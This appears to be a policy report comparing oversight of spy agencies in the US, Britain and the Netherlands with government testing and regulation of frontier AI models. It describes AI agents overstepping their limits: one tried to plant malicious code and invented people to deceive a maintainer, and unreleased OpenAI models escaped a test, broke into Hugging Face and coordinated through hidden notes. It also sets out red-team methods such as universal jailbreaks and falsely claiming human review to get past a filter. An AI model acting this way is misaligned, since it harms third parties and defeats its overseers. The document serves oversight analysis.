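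The USA FREEDOM Act, which Congress passed on June 2, 2015, ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The records stayed with the telephone companies, which had to search them for specific numbers when the court ordered it. The act also required the government to review the court's significant opinions for release, and created a panel of cleared outside advisers with expertise in subjects such as privacy and communications technology. The court must appoint an adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the number of appointments and the number of such findings.

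An adviser might well have challenged the claim that nearly everyone's telephone records were relevant to terrorism. An adviser would have been less likely to discover the problem with the alert list, because the papers given to the judges described the list wrongly. Finding that error required examining how the NSA's computers worked.

In June 2018, the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the new telephone program since 2015. Technical faults had given it some records it had no right to have, and it could not separate them from the rest. The agency suspended the program early in 2019, and Congress let the program's legal authority expire in March 2020.

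## British and Dutch overseers with judges and technical experts

In 2009 the judges of the American surveillance court had to rely on the NSA's own account of how its computers worked. Britain and the Netherlands have since set up overseers who are better able to check such claims. Both countries require independent approval before the most intrusive operations, send inspectors into the agencies, and give the overseers their own technical experts.

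### Britain's double lock

Before 2016, a British minister could approve a telephone tap without a judge's approval, and a senior judge reviewed a selection of warrants afterward. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced a "double lock", which requires a secretary of state and then a judicial commissioner to approve warrants for the most intrusive powers (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2025).

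To tap a suspect's telephone, MI5, the domestic security service, must first persuade the Home Secretary that the tap is necessary and proportionate. If the Home Secretary agrees, a judicial commissioner, who must have held high judicial office, reviews the decision by the standards courts apply to other government decisions. If the commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can take the case to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads the system and has the final say. In an emergency, the Home Secretary can approve the tap alone, but a judicial commissioner must review it within three working days and can stop it.

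The commissioner's office, IPCO, also employs inspectors who check what agencies do once they have permission. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024 across the roughly 600 public authorities it oversees, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The office authorized more than 300,000 applications and warrants. Most were for records such as who called whom, which IPCO staff can approve without a judge.

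Judicial commissioners refuse few applications. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* attributes this to careful preparation by the agencies and rigorous review by the judges. That may be right, but as with the American court's figures, a low refusal rate does not show whether the judges had all the facts.

The 2016 act gave the commissioner a Technology Advisory Panel to explain how technology is changing surveillance and how agencies could use it with less intrusion on privacy. Computer Weekly describes the panel as a group of six academics, former spies and technical experts, chaired by the computer scientist Muffy Calder. The panel has written a guide to judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool for an investigation, though IPCO (2025) notes that the guide does not replace the legal test. The panel has no vote on warrants. Its six advisers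 can help a judge understand a technique that MI5 has described, but they are unlikely to discover a problem in MI5's systems that nobody has mentioned.

### What MI5 did not tell the judges

One such problem already existed when the double lock began. MI5 kept some of the data it obtained under warrants in a computer system that the courts refer to only as the "technology environment". Some of this data came from bulk datasets, which mostly concern people of no interest to MI5. The law required MI5 to control copying and access, review what it held and delete what it no longer needed, but MI5 could not be sure that it was doing so in this system.

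The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about the agencies, later ruled that the failings lasted from late 2014 to April 2019 (Reuters, 2023). Adrian Fulford, the commissioner at the time, concluded that MI5 had understood some of the most serious problems by January 2018 at the latest. MI5 first told his office on February 27, 2019. Until then, judicial commissioners approved warrants partly because MI5 assured them that it handled the data properly. Fulford wrote that he could not reconcile those assurances with what MI5 had known for a long time.

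The tribunal also found that the Home Office had failed to make "adequate enquiries" when it approved bulk surveillance warrants from 2016 to April 2019. The judge's approval therefore added little protection, because the minister and the judge both relied on the same account from MI5. Adding another approver to an AI developer's internal review would have the same weakness if everyone read the same summary.

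Fulford acted quickly once he knew, sending in inspectors in March. On April 5 he ruled that MI5's handling of data had been "undoubtedly unlawful" and put the system under what he called "special measures". But he let MI5 keep using it with extra safeguards, much as the American court had let the NSA keep collecting telephone records in 2009.

The public learned of the problem in May 2019 from a vague statement by the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid. More details emerged the next month in a lawsuit by the civil liberties group Liberty. According to a case summary for the law firm 11KBW by Milford and Bethell (2023), MI5 eventually conceded that it had broken the rules on keeping and deleting data between 2016 and 2019 and should have reported this. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled in favor of Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, and blamed "widespread corporate failure"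 at MI5 and the Home Office. It declared their conduct unlawful but did not quash the warrants.

Liberty's *Mass surveillance and Snoopers' Charter* argues that safeguards are clearly inadequate if an agency can knowingly break them for years without anyone noticing. That is a fair criticism of the judges' approval and the inspections, since neither uncovered the problem before MI5 reported it. But the duty to report did eventually work, and Fulford had enough authority to impose conditions within weeks. The failure was mostly MI5's lack of candor. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal also found that MI5 had breached its duty of candor in an earlier case about bulk data, and a later tribunal judgment records that Privacy International then applied to reopen that case.

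MI5 has also misled judges on other matters. In July 2025 the High Court ruled on false evidence that MI5 had given about an informant known as Agent X. MI5 had claimed that it never confirmed to a BBC reporter that the man worked for it, but the reporter had notes and a recording showing that it had. Without them, the judges might never have found out. That September the Prime Minister directed the commissioner to investigate how the courts came to receive false evidence, according to IPCO.

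### Parliament's two reports on detainees

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses, and has no authority over individual warrants. In 2007 it investigated whether British agencies had helped the United States secretly move terrorism suspects to countries where they might face torture. It criticized the agencies for being slow to notice the pattern but found no evidence that they were complicit.

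The committee investigated again and published a very different account in June 2018. It found 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to foreign agencies after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. In 198 cases, British personnel received information from detainees they knew or suspected had been mistreated. In three cases, MI5 or MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, paid or offered to pay part of the cost of another country's operation to move a detainee. The committee found no sign in the records that the British agencies had a policy of ignoring American mistreatment, but concluded that the agencies had known about it early and could have done more.

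Much of the difference came from access. In 2007 the committee worked under a 1994 law that let agency heads refuse its requests for information, so it relied heavily on what officials chose to tell it. The High Court later learned that the committee had not seen 42 documents about Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the CIA had secretly flown to Morocco. The agencies' earlier searches had apparently missed them, so even honest officials would have given the committee an incomplete account.

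The Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed the committee to investigate past operations and to require information unless a minister vetoed its disclosure. For the second inquiry, the committee and its staff went through about 40,000 original documents. Many came from an earlier inquiry under a retired judge, Peter Gibson, which the government had closed in 2012. The committee learned far more from the records than it had from the briefings, as the Senate had when it investigated CIA interrogations.

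But Prime Minister Theresa May would not let the committee question officers who had been junior at the time, although they were the people most likely to know what had happened in the interrogation rooms. The committee took evidence from four officers, decided that it could not complete an authoritative inquiry on these terms, and ended it. It could show from the files that mistreatment was much more widespread than the first report suggested, but it could not establish who was responsible. In 2019 the government refused to set up a new judge-led inquiry.

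The Investigatory Powers Commissioner now checks how officials follow the rules on sharing intelligence about detainees held overseas. In 2024 the commissioner's office found four breaches and considered them all minor. But in 2023 the Foreign Secretary had denied the commissioner access to some Foreign Office documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The commissioner challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

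The commissioner depends on ministers in other ways. The Home Secretary, who approves MI5's warrants, set IPCO's budget for 2025–26 at £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. Brian Leveson, the current commissioner, warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. The Prime Minister also decides, after consulting the commissioner's office, whether to leave anything out of the published annual report.

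### A Dutch panel with a technical vote

In the Netherlands, a technical expert helps decide whether an operation may begin. Under a 2017 law, the civilian intelligence agency (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD) need a minister's permission to use intrusive powers such as hacking. The request then goes to a panel called the TIB, which has two members with long experience as judges and one with technical expertise. If the panel finds the minister's permission unlawful, the agency may not go ahead.

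The panel asks whether the operation is necessary, whether the harm is proportionate to the purpose, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the agency has targeted the operation as narrowly as possible. The request must also meet the law's formal requirements. Permission usually lasts three months, so the panel reviews a long operation several times a year.

In its annual report for 2025, the TIB says it ruled on 4,615 requests and found 206 unlawful, or 4.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent in 2024. Some of these refusals resulted from carelessness, such as leaving out required information. But in more than half, the panel found that the agency had not shown the intrusion was proportionate. The agencies often wanted to target people or companies that posed no threat themselves but might have information about someone who did.

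The Dutch panel later approved nearly 70 percent of the requests it had refused, after they were revised, for example to narrow the target. The other 60, or 1.3 percent of all requests, were not approved. The American surveillance court denied in full about the same share of proposed applications in 2025, so the Dutch panel's rate of final refusals is not unusual.

One of the hacking requests that the panel refused is better evidence of its technical knowledge. The MIVD had not described the operation's specific technical risks. The panel already knew that such risks existed, and it ruled that neither it nor the minister could judge whether the hack was proportionate without a description of them. The American judges missed this kind of omission in the NSA's reports. One case cannot show how many omissions the panel fails to notice, but it does show why an overseer needs knowledge that doesn't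 come from the application.

The panel also compares the agencies' promises with their results. The agencies had high hopes for intercepting internet traffic in bulk from cables. By the end of 2025, they had added access points and enlarged their teams, but the panel still saw little relevant intelligence for the amount of data collected. The panel takes this into account when an agency asks to continue.

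### Inspectors in the agencies' systems

A second Dutch body, the CTIVD, checks during and after operations whether the agencies obey the law. Its *Jaarverslag 2025* (annual report) explains that its staff have direct access to the agencies' computer systems and can question employees under oath. At least twice a year, for example, they take a sample from those systems to check how the agencies decide whether to report newly discovered software flaws or keep them secret for their own use. The CTIVD publishes what it can and gives the rest to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

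This access lets the CTIVD find problems that would not appear in an application, but under the 2017 law ministers can reject its conclusions. In December 2023 it told the agencies that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with private companies were unlawful because they had no adequate legal basis. Ministers disagreed, and in February 2025 the CTIVD took the dispute to parliament. At the end of that year the agencies were still drafting rules for the partnerships. In another case, the AIVD tightened its methods for investigating criminal networks after the CTIVD and the TIB raised concerns.

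Each overseer can also catch problems the other misses. In an emergency, a minister can approve an operation orally and the TIB reviews it afterward. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the agency must destroy everything it collected. In July 2024 both bodies complained that in most emergency cases over the previous six months, the AIVD had not promptly submitted the written request. Delay gives an agency more time to use the data, which makes it harder to remove everything derived from it. By 2025 most written requests were arriving as quickly as possible, and emergencies had fallen from 4.8 to 2.9 percent of all requests.

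### Moving checks into the operation

The agencies complained that prior approval was too slow for cyber operations. Foreign hackers can switch servers at short notice, and following them might require a new request to the minister and the TIB. The TIB rules on about 96 percent of requests within a week of the minister's approval, which is quick for a legal review but could still be too slow to follow a hacker. An AI developer that changes its internal models every few days could make a similar complaint.

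A temporary law that took effect on July 1, 2024, moved some checks from before an operation to during it. The law covers investigations of countries with offensive cyber programs, such as Russia and China, and expires after four years. An agency's head can now approve the exploratory stage of a hack, in which the agency examines a computer system without breaking in, and the TIB does not review it. An agency can also add a target's new device or account to an existing operation without a new request. In return, the CTIVD can make binding rulings on these activities, ordering the agency to stop or delete the data. Ministers can appeal binding rulings under the law to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

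The agencies got their new powers before their overseer was ready. The government had promised the CTIVD ten extra staff in 2022, but the CTIVD did not have enough office space for them until April 2025. It could not supervise everything the law covered until October 2025, 15 months after the law took effect. The TIB refused to review requests unless the CTIVD could supervise the resulting operations, so the agencies could not fully use some of the new powers. If the TIB had not set this condition, the agencies might have had the faster procedure for more than a year without the supervision meant to replace prior approval.

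By December 2025 the CTIVD had not issued any binding orders to stop an operation or delete data. In a letter attached to Rijkaart and Brekelmans's *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), the interior and defense ministers' early review of the law, the CTIVD said milder interventions had worked, partly because the agencies knew it could issue an order. This is plausible, but the CTIVD had been supervising the full law for only about two months, too short a time to tell whether it would stop an important operation over a minister's objections.

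The appeal has had mixed effects. In May 2025 the Council of State overturned a TIB refusal because the panel had misunderstood how widely the defense minister's permission applied and how the MIVD would reduce the data it collected. The law allowing appeals was meant to make operations faster, but in a December letter to parliament the TIB (2025) explained that it now had to write much longer rulings in case of an appeal, which had delayed a few operations. The ministers say some rulings took more than four weeks, and they want a legal deadline.

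The prospect of an appeal also affected how the TIB handled an operation that had been running for years. It expected to refuse an extension, but worried that interrupting the operation during an appeal would harm national security. It therefore suggested that the agency also apply under the 2017 law, and approved that request immediately. The two laws have different requirements, so the approval may have been proper. But an overseer that helps an agency find another route to approval takes on some responsibility for keeping the operation going.

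Nobody has yet shown how much the faster procedure helps. The ministers concluded from interviews inside the agencies that it had improved speed and flexibility. The TIB, which sees the reported results when an agency asks for an extension, had not noticed the significant extra intelligence that the agencies expected from hacking under the law. Both had little evidence, because only 70 of the TIB's 4,615 cases in 2025 used the law.

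The government nevertheless wants to extend this approach. In August 2026 it published a draft of a permanent law that would reduce prior review and increase checks during operations, as Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe wet geeft inlichtingendiensten veel meer ruimte* (2026) reported. The faster procedure would apply to any country or organization that targets the Netherlands or its interests. The intelligence services could use some powers for longer without separate review, but not bulk interception, taking DNA or entering homes. A single new body would replace the TIB and the CTIVD.

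Both overseers had asked for a merger, since a single body could apply its inspectors' findings to later requests. But in a joint response in September 2026, the CTIVD (2026) and the TIB opposed the draft, arguing that it expands the agencies' powers while weakening or postponing independent checks, and does too little to guarantee the new body's independence, powers and resources. The defense minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, maintains that the threshold for using intrusive powers will stay high. The delay over the CTIVD's offices gives the overseers good reason to want the staff and money in place before they give up prior approval.

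## What government AI evaluators and regulators already see

Dutch law entitles inspectors to open the intelligence agencies' computer systems. British and American government testers have worked with some AI developers' secret systems, but only with the developers' permission. California, New York and the European Union have written rules that require developers to file reports, some of them confidential. These arrangements are the closest existing equivalent to security-cleared oversight of AI, apart from the classified US review, for which the National Security Agency selects the models.

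### From promises to agreements

In November 2023, Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025) and hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. There, 11 countries and the leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. According to AISI, the developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release.

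The American institute, which became CAISI in 2025, agreed with AISI in April 2024 to test models jointly. It announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. The announcement does not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell from it whose secret systems the government has seen.

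CAISI's position was less secure than this list of partners suggests. Congress had not established the agency in law. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen as its director, left within days of starting, reportedly under pressure, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

### What the testers get

A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon will learn little from the public version, which should refuse to answer. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, where testers could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons. AISI has worked on cyber defense with Britain's National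 Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

The fullest public accounts of this access concern work in 2025. That May, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that would comply with harmful requests, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor for such misuse. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, because it would have kept interrupting the tests.

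AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on almost any forbidden request. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. AISI then tested the strengthened safeguards again. By the end, AISI thought they were substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

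CAISI's team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but the testers combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early enough to learn how it was built, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released.

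Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to the filters that protect its Claude models. Testers got past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Another jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers could see the filter's scores as they worked, so they could tell whether each change to an attack was helping.

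These are the companies' own accounts, and neither mentions a finding that the company chose not to fix. But AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and NIST also says the work led to concrete improvements. The testers could attack the systems directly, which is far more access than the CIA or the NSA ever gave a senator.

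However, most of this work examined whether customers could misuse a product. Better filters on the public version do little to make the helpful-only versions used internally safer.

### A few days before release

Testing a finished model usually happens on a much tighter schedule. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Opus 4.6 early in 2026, while CAISI had about a week with each. These figures come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled from developers' documents with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. Apollo Research, which also had early access to Opus 4.6, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. The list includes only cases where someone disclosed the time allowed, so it may not be typical. Still, under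 the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

A short test can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that giving AI agents more computing power changed how difficult a task they could solve, and a tester with three days has little time to try this.

A developer may have been using a model internally for months before government testers examine it. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Opus 4.6 during the later stages of its training, and more of them did so over time. If one of those versions had tampered with research code, a test in the final week would have been too late to prevent it.

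Neither institute's agreements give it the power to delay a release. CAISI can recommend changes, and NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary. AISI can also put pressure on a developer by publishing what it finds. In 2026 it reported a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Developers still chose to release such systems, which may have been reasonable if the remaining flaws were hard to exploit.

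### Britain's missing model

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's computer networks. AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

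A later version, Mythos 5, was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions that AI agents took during AISI's own tests that summer, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code. AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the developer's cyber safeguards, which it says was common practice for measuring a model's full abilities. It has since changed its security arrangements. A cleared oversight body that tests models without safeguards would need its own secure laboratory, because its tests could otherwise cause an accident.

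In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organizations without first letting AISI test it. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Two weeks later, it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was partly "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

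On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. But he would not promise that the access would last, and said a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

AISI cannot legally compel companies to share their models, so it depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In October the British government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The following month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed three things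 among those missing from British rules: legal powers over access to models, controls on internal deployment, and a power to stop. A right to demand models would be an improvement, but Britain would struggle to enforce it against an American company whose own government had told it to refuse.

### Confidential summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state their confidential quarterly summaries and to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that the law never defines "extensively". Developers could therefore argue that heavy use is still just development.

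The summaries also give officials only the company's conclusions and do not have to include test data, methods or logs. The company sets its own criteria for which model changes require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company considers each change minor, the state hears nothing until the next quarterly summary.

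SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and to say whether internal use was involved. It also protects whistleblowers who work on the risk of such incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns within the company. These protections could be more useful than the summaries because, as with the A-12 aircraft, bad news may never reach the people at the top.

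New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. Officials will therefore know which companies to watch, but they won't learn from registration which models a company is using internally. The act covers only models with some connection to New York, and Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in it like California's.

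### Whether Europe's AI Act covers internal models

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Developers that sign the code must write a detailed report on each model they put on the market that could pose a "systemic risk". Charnock and colleagues note that the report must cover how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Regulators may therefore learn something about the internal use of a released model. Kwon and Casper conclude that if a model is never released, regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

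Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers purely internal models, and Pistillo calls this an open question. The argument that it does starts from the act's wording, which covers AI systems that a company puts "into service", including by supplying them "for own use". The act's rules on the underlying models refer only to placing them on the market, but one of its explanatory recitals treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company arguably does this when it connects an unreleased model to its code and training computers.

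The opposing argument relies on two exemptions in the act, one for systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development, and one for research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A developer could claim that a model used only to build its successor is still part of research. Kwon and Casper reply that speeding up commercial development is not purely scientific research, and that the second exemption covers only what happens before a system is in use. Their reading is persuasive for a model that writes much of a company's code every day, but less so for one that a few researchers test for a week.

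Location is a further complication, because an American developer might run its internal model entirely in California. Pistillo therefore also considers the act's rule on systems whose output is used in the EU, which might apply if, for example, the company's European engineers relied on code the model wrote.

If an internal model counts as being on the market, its developer would arguably owe regulators the full report, including test results. That would be much more than California requires.

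### Watching internal use

A regulator that wanted to follow internal use continuously would need more specific information than either SB 53 or the European code requires. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking developers, among other things, what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal ones, how long those models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would also say whether they had tried to make a model fool its monitors. They could report scores on standard tests of research ability with each major internal update, or every 90 days if that came sooner. After a few such reports, an official could notice if human review was declining while the models worked alone for longer.

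These figures would still come from the developer. AISI has started to check one part of internal deployment itself. In July 2026, it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that leading companies use internally. This work is much closer to overseeing internal deployment than testing a chatbot before launch, though both require an invitation. The company still decides whether to begin using a model internally. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation that can block a model before internal use, but this is OpenAI's own process. Kwon and Casper point out that at nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

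AISI and CAISI have more technical skill than any congressional committee, and their testers have worked with the secret systems directly, but they cannot require developers to give them access. California can require developers to report to it, but it receives only summaries. The two kinds of access would be more useful together. SB 53 allows the state to pass developers' reports to the federal government, so CAISI's testers could in principle compare what a company tells California with what they find in its models, though the law does not require anyone to do so.

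## The classified US review of frontier models in 2026

Until spring 2026, CAISI did much of the US government's testing of unreleased AI models under agreements with developers, and published some of the results. Anthropic's Mythos, which the company announced in April but withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, led the spy agencies to get involved. By August, the NSA's director had authority to decide which models needed a special review, and the White House had written rules for that review but refused to publish them.

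### What Congress saw of Mythos

In April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The companies discussed their newest models for cyber work and the danger to critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees that week.

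At a briefing that week, members of the committee also saw how jailbroken models could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles said afterward that most of what they saw was "readily off the shelf" and that Congress was "light years behind". A skeptical member could have had an aide find one of those models and repeat the demonstration, but nobody on the committee could do that with Mythos because Anthropic controlled access to it.

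In May, Anthropic executives demonstrated Mythos live to the committee's members. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* describes them watching the model find software vulnerabilities and reason about them, but mentions no test that the committee chose or ran itself. The members could see that Mythos was capable, but not how often it failed or what Anthropic's staff were using it for. A committee with technical staff could have brought a program with a flaw that only they knew about and asked Anthropic to run Mythos on it. That would still have tested only the model's skill, not how the company supervised it.

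A committee aide said the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of getting such models to federal agencies. Members asked about safeguards, but also about keeping ahead of China and whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon was limiting agencies' access. These are reasonable concerns, but they are more about obtaining the models than overseeing them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had also learned about a powerful technology from its builders and wanted more of it.

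General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, and vice chairman, Mark Warner, on Anthropic's Mythos model. Warner disclosed the meeting but gave no details. Rudd did not have to rely only on Anthropic's word, since the NSA had been testing Mythos itself, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. But the NSA was also a likely user of the model, because it breaks into foreign computers and a model like Mythos could help it do so.

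The NSA's duty to inform would presumably cover any spying it did with Mythos, but it would not cover what Anthropic did with the model inside the company.

### Commerce or the spy agencies

Meanwhile, officials were fighting over who should test the next such model. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* reported that the administration was sharply split over giving intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluations. The White House had proposed putting an evaluation center inside the intelligence community, and officials at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, were resisting. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* also described a third faction, made up of pro-industry officials, and called the dispute a "knife fight".

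CAISI was already losing some of its freedom to talk about its work. It announced new testing agreements on May 5, but within a week the page had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). CAISI's staff were told to take it down but not told why, according to a source in Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

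There is a good case for involving the NSA, because judging whether a model could break into a well-defended network takes skilled hackers, and some of what they need to know is classified. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the agency access to the most capable hacking tools. He wanted the Commerce Department involved too. Commerce's CAISI also had relevant skill, as its testers had found serious flaws in OpenAI's products in 2025.

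The main objection is that the NSA is hard to question. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put AI oversight under civilian control, argued that the work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a spy agency can benefit from a software flaw that everyone else wants fixed. Its overseers have had trouble getting accurate information from it, as the surveillance court learned in 2009.

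### What the order provides

President Trump postponed an executive order on the subject in May, hours before the White House was due to announce the signing. That draft would have given agencies 90 days to test new models, CyberScoop reported. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days. It put the Treasury Department, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing the review, and required them only to consult the Commerce Department.

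The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the agencies to create a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of models' cyber capabilities, and to set a threshold for concern. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold and is therefore a covered frontier model. The agencies must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access. This section of the order does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model.

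Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on October 1 so they can look for weaknesses in their own systems. While the model is still in development, the company can ask whether it is covered. If the NSA's director decides it is, the company can let the government test the model from September 1, under agreed rules on confidentiality and security. The company and the government can also choose together which banks, or other "trusted partners", get it early. The company can decline at any stage, and the order contains no penalty for declining.

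Thirty days is a big improvement on the three working days that Britain's AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. But the government has no right to the model and, under this order, no power to stop its release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss important models if major developers declined to take part or the criteria were too narrow. It added that government systems used for the review would be an attractive target because they would hold sensitive details about many models.

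Developers may be reluctant to refuse a request from the NSA, even though compliance is voluntary. The order leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models.

### Models with no release date

The order has two large gaps for models that stay inside a company. The first is the scope of the NSA's tests. They measure cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but only fair at hacking might never be covered. They also don't show whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, because they measure only what it can do.

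The second is that the 30 days count back from the date when a company plans to release the model to trusted partners. If the company never plans to release it, there is no date to count from. The company may still ask the government about a model under development, but it doesn't have to, and it could use that model for research for a year without the review starting.

The framework that followed seems to have kept this emphasis on release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that officials asked companies for models as close to launch as possible instead of early versions. This makes sense for protecting the public from a product, because an early version may differ a lot from the one customers get, but it is a poor way to find out what a company has been doing with the early versions.

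One reported rule might affect internal use. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited" from accessing it. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff would have restricted access while the government tested the model, but the rule may apply only to the copy under review. Either way, the restriction would come after the developer had finished most of its work on the model.

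In July 2026, OpenAI's models, including an unreleased one, escaped from an internal test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI's researchers traced the behavior back to early May, when agents that were struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. A review tied to a release date would have caught this behavior in May only if OpenAI had been about to release the unreleased model.

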